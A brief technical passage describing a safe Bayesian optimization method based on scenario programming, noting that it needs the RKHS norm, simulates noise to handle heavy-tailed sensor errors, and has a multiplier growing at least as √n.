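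*Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* requires the RKHS norm of f, unlike some other scenario methods. It simulates the noise instead of the function, which lets it handle heavy-tailed sensor errors. Its multiplier adds up simulated worst-case errors from all n readings, so it grows at least as fast as √n when the noise level is constant.
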